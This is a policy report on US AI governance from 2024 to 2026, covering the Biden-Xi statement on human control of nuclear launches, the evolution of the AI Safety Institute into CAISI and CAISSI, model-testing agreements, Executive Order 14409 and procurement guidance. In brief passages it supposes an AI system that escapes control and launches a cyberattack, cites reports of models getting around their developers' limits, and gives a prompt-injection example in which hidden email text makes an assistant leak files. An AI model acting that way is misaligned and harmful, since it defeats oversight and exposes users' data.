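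American officials had wanted a statement like this from China since before the 2024 election. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to match it. The election may have made Biden keener to finish, since this was his last meeting with Xi as president.

Biden and Xi made a political commitment but did not sign a treaty or set up inspections or a procedure for complaints. Compliance would be very hard to check in any case, because satellites that can photograph missile silos can't show what part a computer program plays in a decision to launch.

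The wording is also narrow. A military could comply while using AI to watch for incoming missiles, judge whether an alarm is real and recommend a response, as long as a human gave the final order. A leader with a few minutes to decide might accept the recommendation. American policy already covered more of this process. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States therefore gave up almost nothing by agreeing to the statement, and its value lay in getting China to accept the principle.

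Congress put a related principle into law a few weeks later. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed on 23 December 2024, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for "positive human actions" in executing a president's decision. The section would stand even if the agreement with Xi collapsed, but it only declares policy, with no penalty or ban on spending. Members of both parties had proposed a stronger bill in 2023, which would have forbidden the use of federal money for nuclear launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but it did not pass in that Congress.

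Biden's NSM-25 framework barred the military from taking humans out of nuclear decisions until Trump rescinded the framework in June 2026. The policy in the 2024 act remains, and other military rules, some of them secret, may require a human decision, so the rescission does not mean that American computers may now launch missiles. But Trump has not publicly repeated the commitment to keep humans in nuclear decisions in his main directive on military AI.

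He had a chance to renew it with Xi in September 2026. After their summit, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement. The two governments planned their next exchange for no later than November. Under Biden, they had held only one dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

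It is unclear whether either side has raised the nuclear statement in the new talks. The incident channel could reduce the danger of war in another way. For instance, one government could quickly explain that a cyberattack came from an AI system that had escaped control, not from its armed forces. But even if a government used the channel faithfully, it would not be committing to keep humans in control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

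## The US AI Safety Institute after the change of administration

Biden's Commerce Department set up US AISI inside NIST in late 2023 without an act of Congress, so Trump could have closed it in January 2025, but he kept it. The office has since been renamed twice, to CAISI and CAISSI, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models. But the White House has taken over much of the control that Commerce and NIST had, and the office stopped publishing its evaluations in June 2026.

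### Agreements and a taskforce

In August 2024 US AISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first of their kind between the US government and industry, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release. The institute would study the models' capabilities and safety risks, and work with the companies to reduce those risks.

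Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service points to two other gaps: the agreements did not provide for public reporting of test results, and they did not cover every leading developer. But they were in use before Trump took office. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from both companies before their public release.

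On 20 November 2024, the day the Network first met, US AISI announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to help assess some of the most serious risks, which a Commerce Department office can't easily judge by itself. Testing whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, for example, requires knowing which answers are right, and those are secret. US AISI chaired the taskforce, and the first members came from the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Health departments, including the NSA and several national laboratories.

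The TRAINS taskforce was formed two weeks after the election, but it followed from NSM-25, the memorandum in which Biden had divided model testing between US AISI and the security agencies a month earlier. The taskforce may have given the institute some protection, because other departments would now lose a partner if the institute closed, but it created no legal obstacle to closure.

### Why the bills of 2024 stalled

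Only Congress could give the institute statutory protection. A Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, and the House science committee approved its own bill that September. In December, Perkins Coie's *What To Expect From the New Administration on AI Policy* (2024) said that the institute had bipartisan support but that Congress was unlikely to pass either bill before the inauguration.

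The bills failed because Congress ran out of time, not because of any single vote. They got through committee late in the two-year session, and the House and Senate versions differed. One would have kept the institute's functions under a new name. Congress would have had to reconcile the versions in the few weeks after the election, while it was also trying to finish its defense and spending bills.

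Republicans also had little reason to hurry. They were about to control both chambers of Congress and the White House, so they could write their own version a few months later. Trump had promised to revoke Executive Order 14110, and Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had been attacking Biden's AI policy as a form of censorship. Even a senator who liked the idea of a testing office might not have wanted to pass a bill for Biden to sign.

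The institute stayed open after Trump revoked Biden's order, although Perkins Coie had warned that, without a statute, revocation would probably dissolve it.

### From US AISI to CAISI

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. At the time, NIST was preparing to dismiss probationary employees, who have fewer protections because they are new to their jobs. Much of the institute's staff was probationary because the office was little more than a year old. It is unclear how many people the institute lost.

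In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Announcing the change, his department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*) and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

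CAISI's new mission was to evaluate American AI systems for security, examine foreign systems for possible harm to US interests, work with the defense and intelligence agencies, and represent the United States in international discussions. Biden had already given US AISI much of this work. The main changes were that CAISI emphasized foreign models and no longer treated "safety" as a goal in its own right.

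In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the announcement as a sign that the administration understood that innovation and security belong together. He asked Congress to give the center enough money and authority. The group also pointed out that NIST had begun evaluating AI during Trump's first term, which allowed Republicans to see the office as partly their own.

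CAISI's best-known publication in this period compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with leading American ones and considered what they meant for national security. US AISI could have done the same study under Biden. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to establish the office in law, said it had "many of the same functions" under both presidents, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

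### New agreements in May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Along with those with OpenAI and Anthropic, these agreements gave it access to most of the leading American developers and partly closed the gap in coverage left by the 2024 agreements.

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The exact changes are not public. The new agreements still let the government test models before and after release, and also support testing in classified settings. Staff from other agencies can take part through TRAINS, another late Biden creation that Trump's officials found useful.

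CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, because testing only the public version could miss capabilities that safeguards hide, such as the ability to explain how to attack a power grid.

The number of tests, 40, is little guide to how thorough they were or whether they changed anything, and CAISI published only a few of them. Still, its testing had clearly grown since January 2025, and it had signed up three more companies, which would not have happened if Trump's officials had wanted to weaken the office.

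### The director who lasted four days

The White House was already taking a closer interest in who ran the office. In April 2026 it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also acting director of the office.

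In April 2026 Lutnick had also reportedly invited two White House officials to manage the office with him: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes this to a Commerce Department official who spoke to the news site The Information.

The office soon lost some control over what it could say in public. Within a week of announcing the three new agreements, the Commerce Department deleted the announcement from its website without explanation, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. People familiar with the matter later said that White House officials had ordered the deletion while they finished an executive order on the same subject, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing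 Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. There is no sign that the agreements lapsed.

### The order on access before release

Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. In April, Anthropic had shown that its Mythos model could find thousands of unknown flaws in common operating systems and web browsers. This ability can help a company repair its software or help a hacker break into it. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) reads the order as part of a turn away from Trump's original hands-off policy and cites reports of models getting around their developers' limits.

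According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary process. It would work roughly as follows:

- A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
- The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of how well the model can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks.
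- If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as banks or power companies.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can repair weaknesses in their own systems early.

For example, a developer that planned to give a covered model to a group of power companies on 31 October could let the government examine it from 1 October. Trump did not set a waiting period between release to partners and release to the public.

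Trump had refused to sign an earlier draft in May. That draft allowed the government 90 days, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a still earlier draft would have made the process mandatory. The final order rules this out by stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a licensing or permit requirement.

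Trump did not mention CAISI in the order. He put the Treasury Department, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of designing the process, and told them to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. This gave Commerce a larger role than in the May draft, which had left the secretary out of the consultations. But the NSA's director does not have to consult Commerce or NIST when deciding whether a model is covered.

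| | August 2024 agreements | May 2026 agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Any developer of a covered model that agrees |
| Lead office | US AISI | CAISI, with other agencies through TRAINS | NSA decides which models are covered |
| Access | Before and after release | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
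| Main concern | Capabilities and safety risks | National security risks | Cyber capabilities |

The order is narrower than the company agreements because only cyber capabilities make a model "covered". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. CAISI could still test such a model under its agreements with companies.

Some administration officials complained that Trump had given a new group work CAISI was already doing. The case for the NSA is that it knows far more about cyberattacks, many of them secret, than an office of NIST could, while CAISI already had experienced testers and the developers' trust. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve and strengthen CAISI, but the company had its own interest in this, since security officials might be more willing than NIST's scientists to delay a product.

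Developers can refuse to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the process will have gaps if major ones do, or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers. But refusing may be difficult. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, so developers knew that the government had other ways to stop a release. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners as a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration.

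The administration finished the framework in August, and a White House official confirmed this to CBS News without describing the contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell exactly what part the office plays. CNA reports that the office has a role, and Transformer had heard that it would be "crucial".

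### The end of published evaluations

About a week after Trump signed the order, the press reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out the order. The office kept testing models and working with other agencies. Hindustan Times noted that CAISI, as a civilian agency, had been able to share its findings with researchers and the public, and that analysts thought this would be less likely if security agencies took more control.

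The risk of misuse is a reasonable argument for keeping some results secret, but it does not require a complete halt. A report that explains how a model breaks into hospital computers could teach people to do it, but an office can leave out dangerous details and still publish its general findings, as the Canadian members of the Network recommended in July 2026. The original justification for the halt has also weakened with time. The framework was ready in August, yet the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found in November that the office was still not publishing. Members of Congress had been asking why since August.

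The office no longer publishes the results of its own tests, but it can still advise companies on how to test. The Associated Press says it has stopped publishing "its research", which is slightly too broad, because NIST has since listed new guidance from the office on how developers should prepare for and respond to incidents while training and testing their models.

The office also had little say in the government's most important decisions about particular models. In June it appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the restriction, and Fall was briefed on the model's capabilities. But according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a contest for influence among Trump's advisers and business leaders, and the test results had little effect. The office had similarly little influence when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

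One sign of CAISI's reduced visibility is that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately or in classified form.

### CAISSI and the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order adopting "super intelligence", or SI, as the government's term for AI. He argued that current systems far exceed what scientists imagined when they chose the older name, according to the text quoted in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). NIST last modified its long-standing topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence around the same time.

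This renaming changed even less than the one in 2025. NIST's page for the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, much as Biden had in NSM-25. The new word came from a government-wide policy, not from a decision about the office.

On the day he signed the order, Trump also announced a voluntary accord in which leading technology companies promised to monitor their models, hire independent auditors and have board committees oversee the results. The four steps quoted by RedState do not include testing by CAISSI. The companies could ask CAISSI for help, but they could also meet their promise by hiring a private auditor. The administration has not explained how it will check that they keep it.

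On 12 October, The Information reported that the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISSI officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the transfer was needed because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the office's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. The accounts are consistent, but the informal arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to know who approves the office's findings.

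Critics fear that political officials could soften or suppress results that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued for leaving the testing to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the office more attention and money. They have a point, because in June the office had good testers, but the people making decisions could ignore them.

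Britain's experience suggests that an institute's closeness to political power is not harmful in itself. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, yet the institute's findings still appear in developers' own documents. CAISI has moved closer to the White House but has lost the ability to publish, so the public can't compare its findings with what officials say about them.

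The office had no legal independence, since it always belonged to a department run by the president's appointees and no statute protected its director or its reports. In practice, its independence came from NIST's reputation for technical work, its specialist staff and its habit of publishing. That independence proved easy to take away, although some of the specialists were still there in mid-2026, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who leads its work on AI safety.

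### Money and staff compared with Britain

Congress gave the office $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its regular budget stayed the same under Trump while the number of models to test grew.

The Associated Press puts the US institute's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer writes that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

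The two ratios probably differ mainly because Transformer and the Associated Press count the American money differently. The Associated Press counts only the regular $10 million. Transformer also includes a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund for improving agencies' computer systems. The office is spending the loan over two years, which raises its 2026 total to about $15 million. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and almost six times $15 million is a little under $90 million, so the two ratios imply similar British budgets.

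The lower American figure better reflects what the office can rely on, because the loan will run out, but Transformer's figure better reflects what it could do in 2026. On that basis, Britain has nearly twice as much money per employee, which it could spend on higher pay or on computing power for tests. Pay is a particular problem in the United States because, as Kratsios told Congress, people with the necessary skills can easily earn more in the private sector.

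### H.R. 9363

Members of both parties have tried again to write the office into law. In January 2026 Obernolte argued that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to create its own agency, and Kratsios, speaking for the White House, supported a statute. Obernolte stressed the office's evaluations of models, while Kratsios wanted it to concentrate on technical standards, which he considered NIST's real strength. In February four senators, two from each party, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act.

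Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan included the office in the Great American AI Act, a draft they released on 4 June. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the office from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also have stopped states from regulating how companies develop the most advanced models, a provision most Democrats opposed as written. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills.

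In the summer of 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, which appears to be the bill Transformer calls the AI Security and Innovation Act. The bill would write the office's current functions into law and authorize $20 million a year, twice the office's regular budget but only a third more than it had in 2026 with the loan. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

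Obernolte thinks the office needs closer to $100 million a year, which would exceed the British budget. He offered an amendment for that amount in committee and withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the office would need. Transformer gives a different reason for the lower figure, a House rule that limits how much a bill can authorize. Both may have played a part. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the larger sum.

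By mid-September the House had not voted on any of the bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and said Congress could combine the pieces into one bill for a vote in December. H.R. 9363 does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

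Combining the bills could help H.R. 9363 reach the House floor, but it could also draw a measure that almost nobody opposes into the dispute over state laws. The 2024 bills had a similar problem. Broad support for the office has won committee votes in two successive Congresses, but it has never been urgent enough to win a vote in the full House or Senate.

If it passed, the bill would mainly protect the office's existence, since a president could no longer abolish it with a Commerce Department announcement. It would give the testing some protection by listing it in law as one of the office's tasks, though developers could still refuse to hand over their models. It would probably do least for the office's independence. The bill calls for a study of whether to move the office out of NIST and give it more authority, but as Transformer describes it, nothing in the bill would stop the White House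 from removing another director or keeping test results secret.

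## January 2025 executive orders, procurement guidance and unfinished rules

Trump also inherited two executive orders that Biden had signed in his last week, recent guidance on how agencies buy AI, and two proposed reporting rules. By the end of July 2025 he had revoked one order, amended the other and replaced the guidance, and work on the proposed rules had stopped. But a president can cancel a document and continue the work it described, so these changes are a poor guide to which policies survived.

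| Measure | The document | The work |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14141, on data centers | Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 | Agencies still offer federal land, without Biden's conditions |
| Executive Order 14144, on cybersecurity | Trump amended it on 6 June 2025 | One of five AI tasks continued in full and one in part |
| M-24-18, on buying AI | OMB replaced it on 3 April 2025 | Most contract protections continued |
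| Proposed reports on the largest models and clusters | BIS did not finalize it | Voluntary testing took the place of compulsory reports |
| Proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers | BIS did not finalize it | BIS adopted narrower checks in 2026 |

### Federal land for data centers

In Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), Biden offered companies federal land for "frontier AI data centers", meaning those able to train models about as good as the best available. According to Ben Buchanan, work on energy for AI dated back to a meeting in September 2024, so the election did not prompt it.

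Biden set a very fast timetable:

| Date | Task |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | The Defense and Energy departments each identify at least three sites, if possible |
| 15 March 2025 | The Interior Department identifies land for clean power plants and, if possible, at least five zones for geothermal energy |
| 31 March 2025 | Defense and Energy invite proposals, with 30 days to reply |
| 30 June 2025 | They announce the winners and set the lease terms |
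| End of 2025 | Agencies issue all construction permits, if the law allows |
| 1 January 2026 | Target for starting construction |
| 31 December 2027 | Target for running at full capacity |

Biden offered companies land and faster approvals. They would have paid nearly all the costs, including market rent, new power lines, the government's environmental reviews and the eventual removal of the buildings.

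The strictest condition was that by the time a data center opened, its owner had to have bought enough new clean power to meet its needs hour by hour, from plants that could deliver electricity to the site. A data center running constantly at 500 megawatts, for example, uses 12,000 megawatt-hours a day. A solar farm could generate that total but would produce nothing at night, so the owner would also have needed batteries or a source that runs after dark. Biden counted nuclear, geothermal and hydroelectric plants as clean, along with fossil fuel plants that captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. Ordinary gas plants would not have counted. Biden also excluded the output of existing nuclear plants, to avoid taking clean power away from other customers.

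The labor provisions were weaker. Biden told the departments to consider whether a bidder planned to pay prevailing wages, hire registered apprentices and sign a project labor agreement, a contract with unions that sets the terms of a construction job before hiring begins. These labor plans were one of 16 criteria for choosing winners, and the departments could disregard any criterion they did not think served national defense, national security or the public interest.

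Tenants had to follow security standards for their buildings, networks, suppliers and model weights. NIST and US AISI would choose the standards. Tenants also had to report their investors and limit the role of any investor the departments considered a security risk. They had to buy a share of their advanced chips from American factories, or at least plan to qualify such chips for use.

Tenants also had to sign a memorandum of understanding with US AISI so that it could evaluate models developed or run at the site. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed such memoranda voluntarily in August 2024, but under Biden's order, a company that refused would have lost access to the land.

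If a company had signed a lease with these terms, the contract would have bound both sides even if a later president had revoked the order the next day. Such leases were one of the few devices in Biden's late AI measures that could have constrained a successor. They were useless for that purpose, however, because Biden's officials had only six days left, too little time to sign any, and Trump's own secretaries would have picked the tenants and written the leases.

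### Trump's version of the site program

Trump left the order in force for six months, then revoked it on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025). In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House complained that Biden would have burdened data centers on federal land with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements".

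The complaint about climate is fair, since the clean power condition was central to Biden's plan. The complaint about diversity has less support in the text. Biden's criteria for sites and tenants include local health, consultation with tribes and labor standards, partly by reference to an earlier order on jobs, but they contain no diversity target.

Trump kept the offer of land, telling the Interior and Energy departments to make sites available and the Defense Department to lease suitable military land by competition, as Biden had. The Energy Department listed 16 possible locations in April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force. It named the first four, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, the day after Trump revoked the order.

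He changed the terms, though:

- **Power:** Trump dropped the clean power condition. The energy equipment eligible for help under his order includes gas pipelines, gas turbines, coal equipment, and nuclear and geothermal plants. He did not name solar or wind.
- **Money:** Biden expected companies to pay their own way, but Trump told the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. Projects generally qualify if they add more than 100 megawatts of demand or if the sponsor commits at least $500 million.
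- **Labor and model testing:** The order has no labor criteria and no role for the Commerce Department's AI testing office.
- **Timing:** Trump set no minimum number of sites and no date for leases. The defense secretary offers land when he considers it "necessary or desirable".

Trump went further than Biden in easing the permit process for data centers. Biden had asked for dedicated review staff and a single environmental study of the effects that data centers have in common, so that reviewers would not have to repeat the same analysis for each site. Trump ordered a similar shared review for endangered species, covering ten years of construction. He also told agencies to create new exemptions from environmental review, and to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger such a review. A $900 million federal loan to a $2 billion data center would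 therefore not normally trigger a review, although a lease of federal land still might.

Trump therefore kept the program but cancelled its conditions. The revocation left technology companies that wanted federal land better off. Clean energy developers and construction unions were worse off, as was US AISI's successor, which lost a chance to make model testing compulsory for some companies. The Energy and Defense departments could still write such terms into individual leases, because Trump's order does not forbid it.

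### AI in the cybersecurity order

Biden signed Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (White House, 2025), on 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office. Most of it dealt with ordinary software, government networks and encryption, but it also gave agencies five tasks on AI. Trump kept the order but rewrote parts of it on 6 June 2025 in Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (White House, 2025).

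| Biden's task | Biden's deadline | Trump's change |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot program using AI to defend energy infrastructure | 180 days after a Pentagon research agency's AI contest ended | Cut |
| Pentagon program using advanced AI models for cyber defense | 13 October 2025 | Cut |
| Priority funding for new datasets on cyber defense, and access for researchers to existing ones | 15 June 2025 | Funding cut; access kept, due 1 November 2025 |
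| Priority for research on four topics, including the security of code written by AI | 15 June 2025 | Cut |
| Tracking flaws in AI software alongside other software flaws | 15 June 2025 | Kept, due 1 November 2025 |

The amendment came nine days before three of the deadlines and gave agencies that had nearly finished their work on datasets and software flaws another four and a half months. Trump also added the White House science office and the national cyber director to the group overseeing the work on software flaws.

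Trump did not explain his choices in the order. The tasks he kept cost little, because agencies can share datasets they already own and add AI flaws to the systems they already use to record software flaws. For example, if someone discovers that hidden text in an email can make an AI assistant leak files, agencies are supposed to log the problem and warn one another, as they would with a flaw in a web browser. The tasks he cut would have required new programs or money from research budgets.

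Trump's edit cut the Pentagon's task of using AI models for cyber defense, but the Pentagon could still do this without an executive order. Hostility to AI cannot explain the cut, because the same edit deleted Biden's statement that the government "must accelerate the development and deployment of AI", a view Trump had promoted since his first week in office.

The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) interprets the whole amendment as a shift away from federal responsibility for cybersecurity, with some duties passing to industry and others disappearing. The changes outside the AI section support this interpretation. Trump removed Biden's plan for software suppliers to send the government evidence that they followed secure practices, and for officials to check that evidence and publish the results. He kept a requirement for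 suppliers of internet-connected consumer devices to put a federal security label on them by January 2027. The interpretation fits the AI section less well, because the task that was kept in full there belongs entirely to government agencies.

Biden's energy pilot, which Trump cut, would have used AI to find and repair weaknesses in the systems that run power plants and grids. A year later, in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, Trump asked developers to give trusted partners, possibly including power companies, early access to powerful models so that they could do much the same. By then the need was more obvious than in 2025, because Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws.

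### Two versions of the purchasing guidance

The federal government buys most of its AI from companies, so its contracts largely determine what it can learn about a system and what the vendor may do with government data. Shalanda Young, Biden's budget director, signed the procurement guidance, M-24-18, on 24 September 2024, and her office published it on 3 October, according to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024). Biden had asked for it in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023.

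Some requirements in OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024) took effect before Trump took office. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to bring contracts for AI that affected people's rights or safety into compliance, though they could seek extensions and waivers. For other AI, the guidance applied to contracts that agencies put out to bid from 23 March 2025.

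Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) traces the replacement of Biden's AI procurement guidance to Trump's order of 23 January, which told OMB to revise the guidance to fit his policy of American AI dominance. Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, issued the new memorandum, M-25-22, on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline. Biden's general rules for new contracts had applied for 11 days by then.

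Vought rescinded the old guidance immediately but applied the new guidance only to contracts put out to bid on or after 30 September. For almost six months, agencies apparently had no special rules for AI in new contracts, although general purchasing law and OMB's separate guidance on using AI still applied.

In OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), Vought kept much of Young's text, in places word for word. Both versions leave out intelligence agencies and national security systems. Both exempt common products with minor AI features, and both use the example of a word processor that corrects spelling. The main duties compare as follows:

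| Subject | M-24-18 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses needing extra care | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Government data | Contracts should bar vendors from training public or commercial AI on it without consent | Contracts must do so |
| Dependence on one vendor | Agencies must take steps to avoid it | The same, with required contract terms |
| Independent tests | Agencies use their own data, hidden from the vendor where practicable | The same |
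| Bias | Where appropriate, vendors must supply test results for demographic groups | No specific test; agencies consider risks to civil rights |
| Serious failures | Vendors report them within 72 hours, or in a timely manner, where practicable | No reporting deadline |
| New AI features | Agencies should require advance notice | Agencies should consider requiring it |
| General-purpose generative AI | Vendors mark realistic images, audio and video as AI-made | No such duty; OMB promises a separate guide |

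AI is "high-impact" if its output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects, among other things, someone's civil rights, access to housing or credit, health or safety. Despite the new name, these are largely the uses that Biden's officials meant when they wrote about risks to rights and safety.

Suppose an agency buys a system to screen applications for disability benefits. Under both the Biden and Trump versions of OMB's purchasing guidance, the agency has to identify the risk, test the system on data the vendor has not seen, monitor it during the contract, and keep the vendor from reusing applicants' records to train a commercial product. Under Biden's version, the agency would also normally have required the vendor to show how accurate the system was for different groups of applicants, report serious malfunctions within about three days, and help when applicants appealed.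 Under Trump's version, the agency may still ask for these things, but the guidance does not direct it to.

Vought also narrowed Young's requirement that contracts not stop agencies from disclosing how they test a system and what they find. His version covers only disclosure "internally", so a vendor could insist on keeping poor results from the public.

Trump strengthened some duties and added others. Agencies must include contract terms that guard against dependence on a single vendor, such as rights to move data and models elsewhere, and federal policy is now to buy American AI where the law allows. On 23 July 2025, Trump also ordered agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. This brought concern about bias back into federal contracts, but "bias" now meant political slant rather than unequal treatment of applicants.

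When the White House (2025) announced the change, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI. The new guidance is shorter and drops several reports that agencies had to send OMB, but vendors still face testing, monitoring and limits on the use of government data.

One reason for the continuity is the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which both budget directors cited. It requires OMB to ensure that AI contracts follow the government's guidance on using AI. But the Act does not explain why the rules are so detailed, since Vought could have complied with much vaguer ones. He probably kept the protections against data misuse and dependence on one vendor because they save the government money and give it more bargaining power with technology companies, which appeals to both political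 parties.

Young included only one protection for her guidance, a footnote saying that its provisions were meant to stand separately, so that if a court blocked one, the others would survive. The clause was meant to guard against lawsuits and would not have slowed down a new budget director.

M-25-22 has lasted longer than the guidance it replaced. The OECD added it to its database of AI policies in May 2026 under the title *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026), which suggests that it was still current then.

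### Reports on the largest models and clusters

The two proposed rules also came from Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In September 2024 BIS proposed regular reports from American companies that did either of two things:

- trained an AI model using more than 10^26 operations;
- acquired or built a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and internal connections faster than 300 gigabits per second.

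A cluster would have reached the second threshold with about 100,000 H100s if BIS counted operations on 16-bit numbers, or half as many if it counted operations on 8-bit numbers. Running at 40 percent of its peak speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a model. BIS could therefore have learned of a cluster before its owner trained a reportable model on it.

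Every quarter, companies would have told BIS whether they had crossed any of the thresholds or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions would have covered how the company protected its training runs and model weights from theft, who owned the weights, and what its safety tests had found, including whether the model could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to cross the thresholds, and had already tested the questions in a pilot survey.

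The proposal would have required companies to give BIS information, but not to get permission before training or releasing a model. BIS justified it under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industries that matter to national defense. Critics thought this stretched a law about military supplies to cover commercial software. BIS could answer that the armed forces would depend on these models and that it had surveyed other industries the same way.

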